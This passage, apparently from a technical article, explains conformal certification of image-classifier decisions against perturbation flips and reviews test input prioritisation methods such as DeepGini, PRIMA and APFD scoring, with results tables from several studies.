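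With 999 calibration inputs and a risk level of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest value, because 1,000 × 0.95 = 950. At this risk level, the method needs at least 19 calibration inputs. With only 18, the threshold would be the 19th smallest value, which does not exist, so the method certifies nothing.

If the method certifies a new input and one of the perturbations flips it, the input's R must be above the threshold. Certification means that the input's margin is above the threshold, and R is at least as large as the margin because a flip requires a margin of at most √2 times the displacement.

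If the new input comes from the same source as the 999 calibration inputs, its R is equally likely to take any place when all 1,000 values are sorted. It exceeds the 950th smallest calibration value only if it is among the largest 50, which has a probability of 50/1,000, or 5%. The probability that an input is certified and then flips is therefore at most 5%.

The 5% guarantee limits the share of all inputs that are certified and then flip, not the share of certified inputs that flip. If the method certifies 23% of inputs, the guarantee still holds if a fifth of those flip, since they make up only 4.6% of all inputs. For the frozen convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the method certified only 1.2% of images at the 5% level, so the guarantee would have held even if every certified image had flipped.

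In practice, certified inputs hardly ever flipped. The table gives averages over 84 evaluations of frozen networks.

| Risk level | Certified | Certified and flipped | Accuracy, certified | Accuracy, not certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.00% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

At the 5% level, only about one in a thousand certified images flipped. The rate is so low because the method treats every displacement as if it pointed in the worst direction, and uses each calibration image's largest displacement. It therefore certifies few inputs unless the margins are large. For the vision transformers on STL-10, it certified 63.5% of images, so perturbing only the rest would take about 3.2 runs per image on average instead of seven.

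The guarantee covers only flips, not errors, because the method never uses true labels. The classifier is highly accurate on the certified images because their margins are large. Anyone who only wants accurate decisions can use labelled data to set a cut-off on the margin and skip the perturbations.

The accuracy of certified images rose slightly as the risk level became less strict, even though the lower threshold should let in less certain decisions. At the strictest level, some evaluations probably had so few certified images that a single mistake pulled down the average.

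The guarantee no longer holds when new inputs differ from the calibration inputs. Kalita and Singh calibrated the method on clean CIFAR-10 images and applied it to corrupted ones. It certified too few of the corrupted images to be of much use (0.02% to 0.8%, compared with 0.1% to 3.3% of the clean images), but none of the certified images flipped. Attacks could be more dangerous, because a strong attack gives the wrong class a large margin, and the method relies on a large margin to certify an image.

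### Choosing which inputs to label first

A ranking of doubtful decisions has a second use. A company may have thousands of unlabelled inputs on which to test a classifier and enough money to label only a few hundred. Software engineers call the task of finding the errors early "test input prioritisation". They usually measure success by the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). If m of the n inputs are errors, and they appear at positions r₁ to r_m in the ranking, then

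APFD = 1 − (r₁ + … + r_m)/(n × m) + 1/(2n)

In the invented example of six predictions, labelling the least confident predictions first finds the two errors, F and C, in positions 1 and 4. The APFD is 1 − 5/12 + 1/12, or 0.67. A perfect ranking would put the errors in positions 1 and 2, for an APFD of 0.83.

With no ties, APFD is a rescaled AUROC. If e is the classifier's error rate,

APFD = (1 − e) × AUROC + e/2

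The highest possible APFD is therefore 1 − e/2, which is lower for less accurate classifiers, so APFDs from different datasets are not directly comparable.

A method called PRIMA brought perturbations into this field. *ActGraph* (2022) describes it as the state of the art at the time. PRIMA makes many altered copies, or "mutants", of each input and of the network itself. It prioritises inputs whose predicted class often changes, on the assumption that these are more likely to be misclassified. With 100 mutants of each kind, every input needs about 200 extra runs. *ActGraph* criticises PRIMA for needing so many runs, and *MetaSel* (2025) left PRIMA out of its comparison for the same reason.

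Much simpler scores are hard to beat here too. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) compared 39 ways of ranking inputs, training each network 100 times. They set out to replicate the success of DeepGini, a score that Yang Feng and colleagues introduced in 2020. DeepGini is one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities, which is 0.27 for the photograph with probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042.

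The table gives the APFD for some of the methods. "Mixed" test sets contain clean and corrupted images. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network 200 times with random parts switched off. Distance-based surprise compares an input's features with those of the training data, and neuron activation coverage counts how many of the network's units the input activates strongly.

| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, mixed | CIFAR-10, clean | Film reviews, clean | Time on MNIST |
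|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 98.2% | 88.1% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 1 s |
| DeepGini | 98.2% | 87.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 1 s |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 97.4% | 90.6% | not given | 60.4% | 221 s |
| Distance-based surprise | 92.5% | 69.7% | 61.2% | 66.2% | 1,060 s |
| Neuron activation coverage | 38.6% | 45.0% | 48.6% | 26.5% | 11 s |

DeepGini beat the coverage and surprise methods, as Feng and colleagues had reported, but Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference between DeepGini and the plain maximum softmax probability. Their results on the film reviews are identical because both scores give the same ranking when there are two classes. Coverage was often worse than a random order, which would score about 50%. The CIFAR-10 figures are low partly because the network was only about 69% accurate, which limits the APFD to about 85%. DeepGini's result there converts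 to an AUROC of about 0.80.

The results also depend on the test data. DeepGini scored over 98% on the attacked images that Feng and colleagues had used, but over 10 percentage points less on the mixed MNIST set. Weiss and Tonella explain that many attacks stop as soon as the class changes, so the original class still has a high probability and the mistake is easy to detect from a softmax score.

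Weiss and Tonella did not test PRIMA, so their results don't settle whether mutants find errors that softmax scores miss. The weak results for stability on clean images are a reason to doubt that they do, but PRIMA also alters the network, which the six image perturbations don't do. *RiskBlend* (2026) compares its own method for tabular data with DeepGini and with a mutant-based method, MLPrior, which alters the model and selected features of each input.

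A fragility check can run fewer mutated networks on each input by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) ranks attacked inputs by how often mutated networks change their class, and uses a sequential probability ratio test to decide when to stop. Suppose the check must distinguish inputs that flip on 40% of mutants from inputs that flip on 5%, with a 5% risk of error either way. Each flip multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 8, and each unchanged prediction multiplies them by 0.63. Testing stops when the odds pass 19 to 1 in either direction. Two flips in a row are enough to call an input fragile, but it takes seven unchanged predictions in a row to call one stable, so stopping early avoids the most mutant runs on fragile inputs.

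The strongest recent results come from a method that doesn't perturb the input. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026, *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*) measure how densely each class's training examples surround a new input in the network's feature space. The input gets a high priority if a rival class is nearly as dense there as the predicted class, or if the predicted class itself is sparse. They compared the method with 23 others, including softmax scores and one based on adversarial robustness, on six combinations of model and dataset, each with clean, corrupted and attacked inputs. It had the best APFD (average percentage of faults detected) in 14 of the 18 cases and the second best in the other four. These results come from the method's inventors. The method also needs access to the training data and the network's internals.

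The inputs most likely to be errors may be only slightly better than random ones for improving the classifier. When Weiss and Tonella retrained their networks on the top-ranked inputs, the methods in their main comparison improved accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points more than random selection did. A team also can't estimate the overall error rate from the top-ranked inputs alone, because it chose them as likely errors. It needs to label a separate random sample for that.
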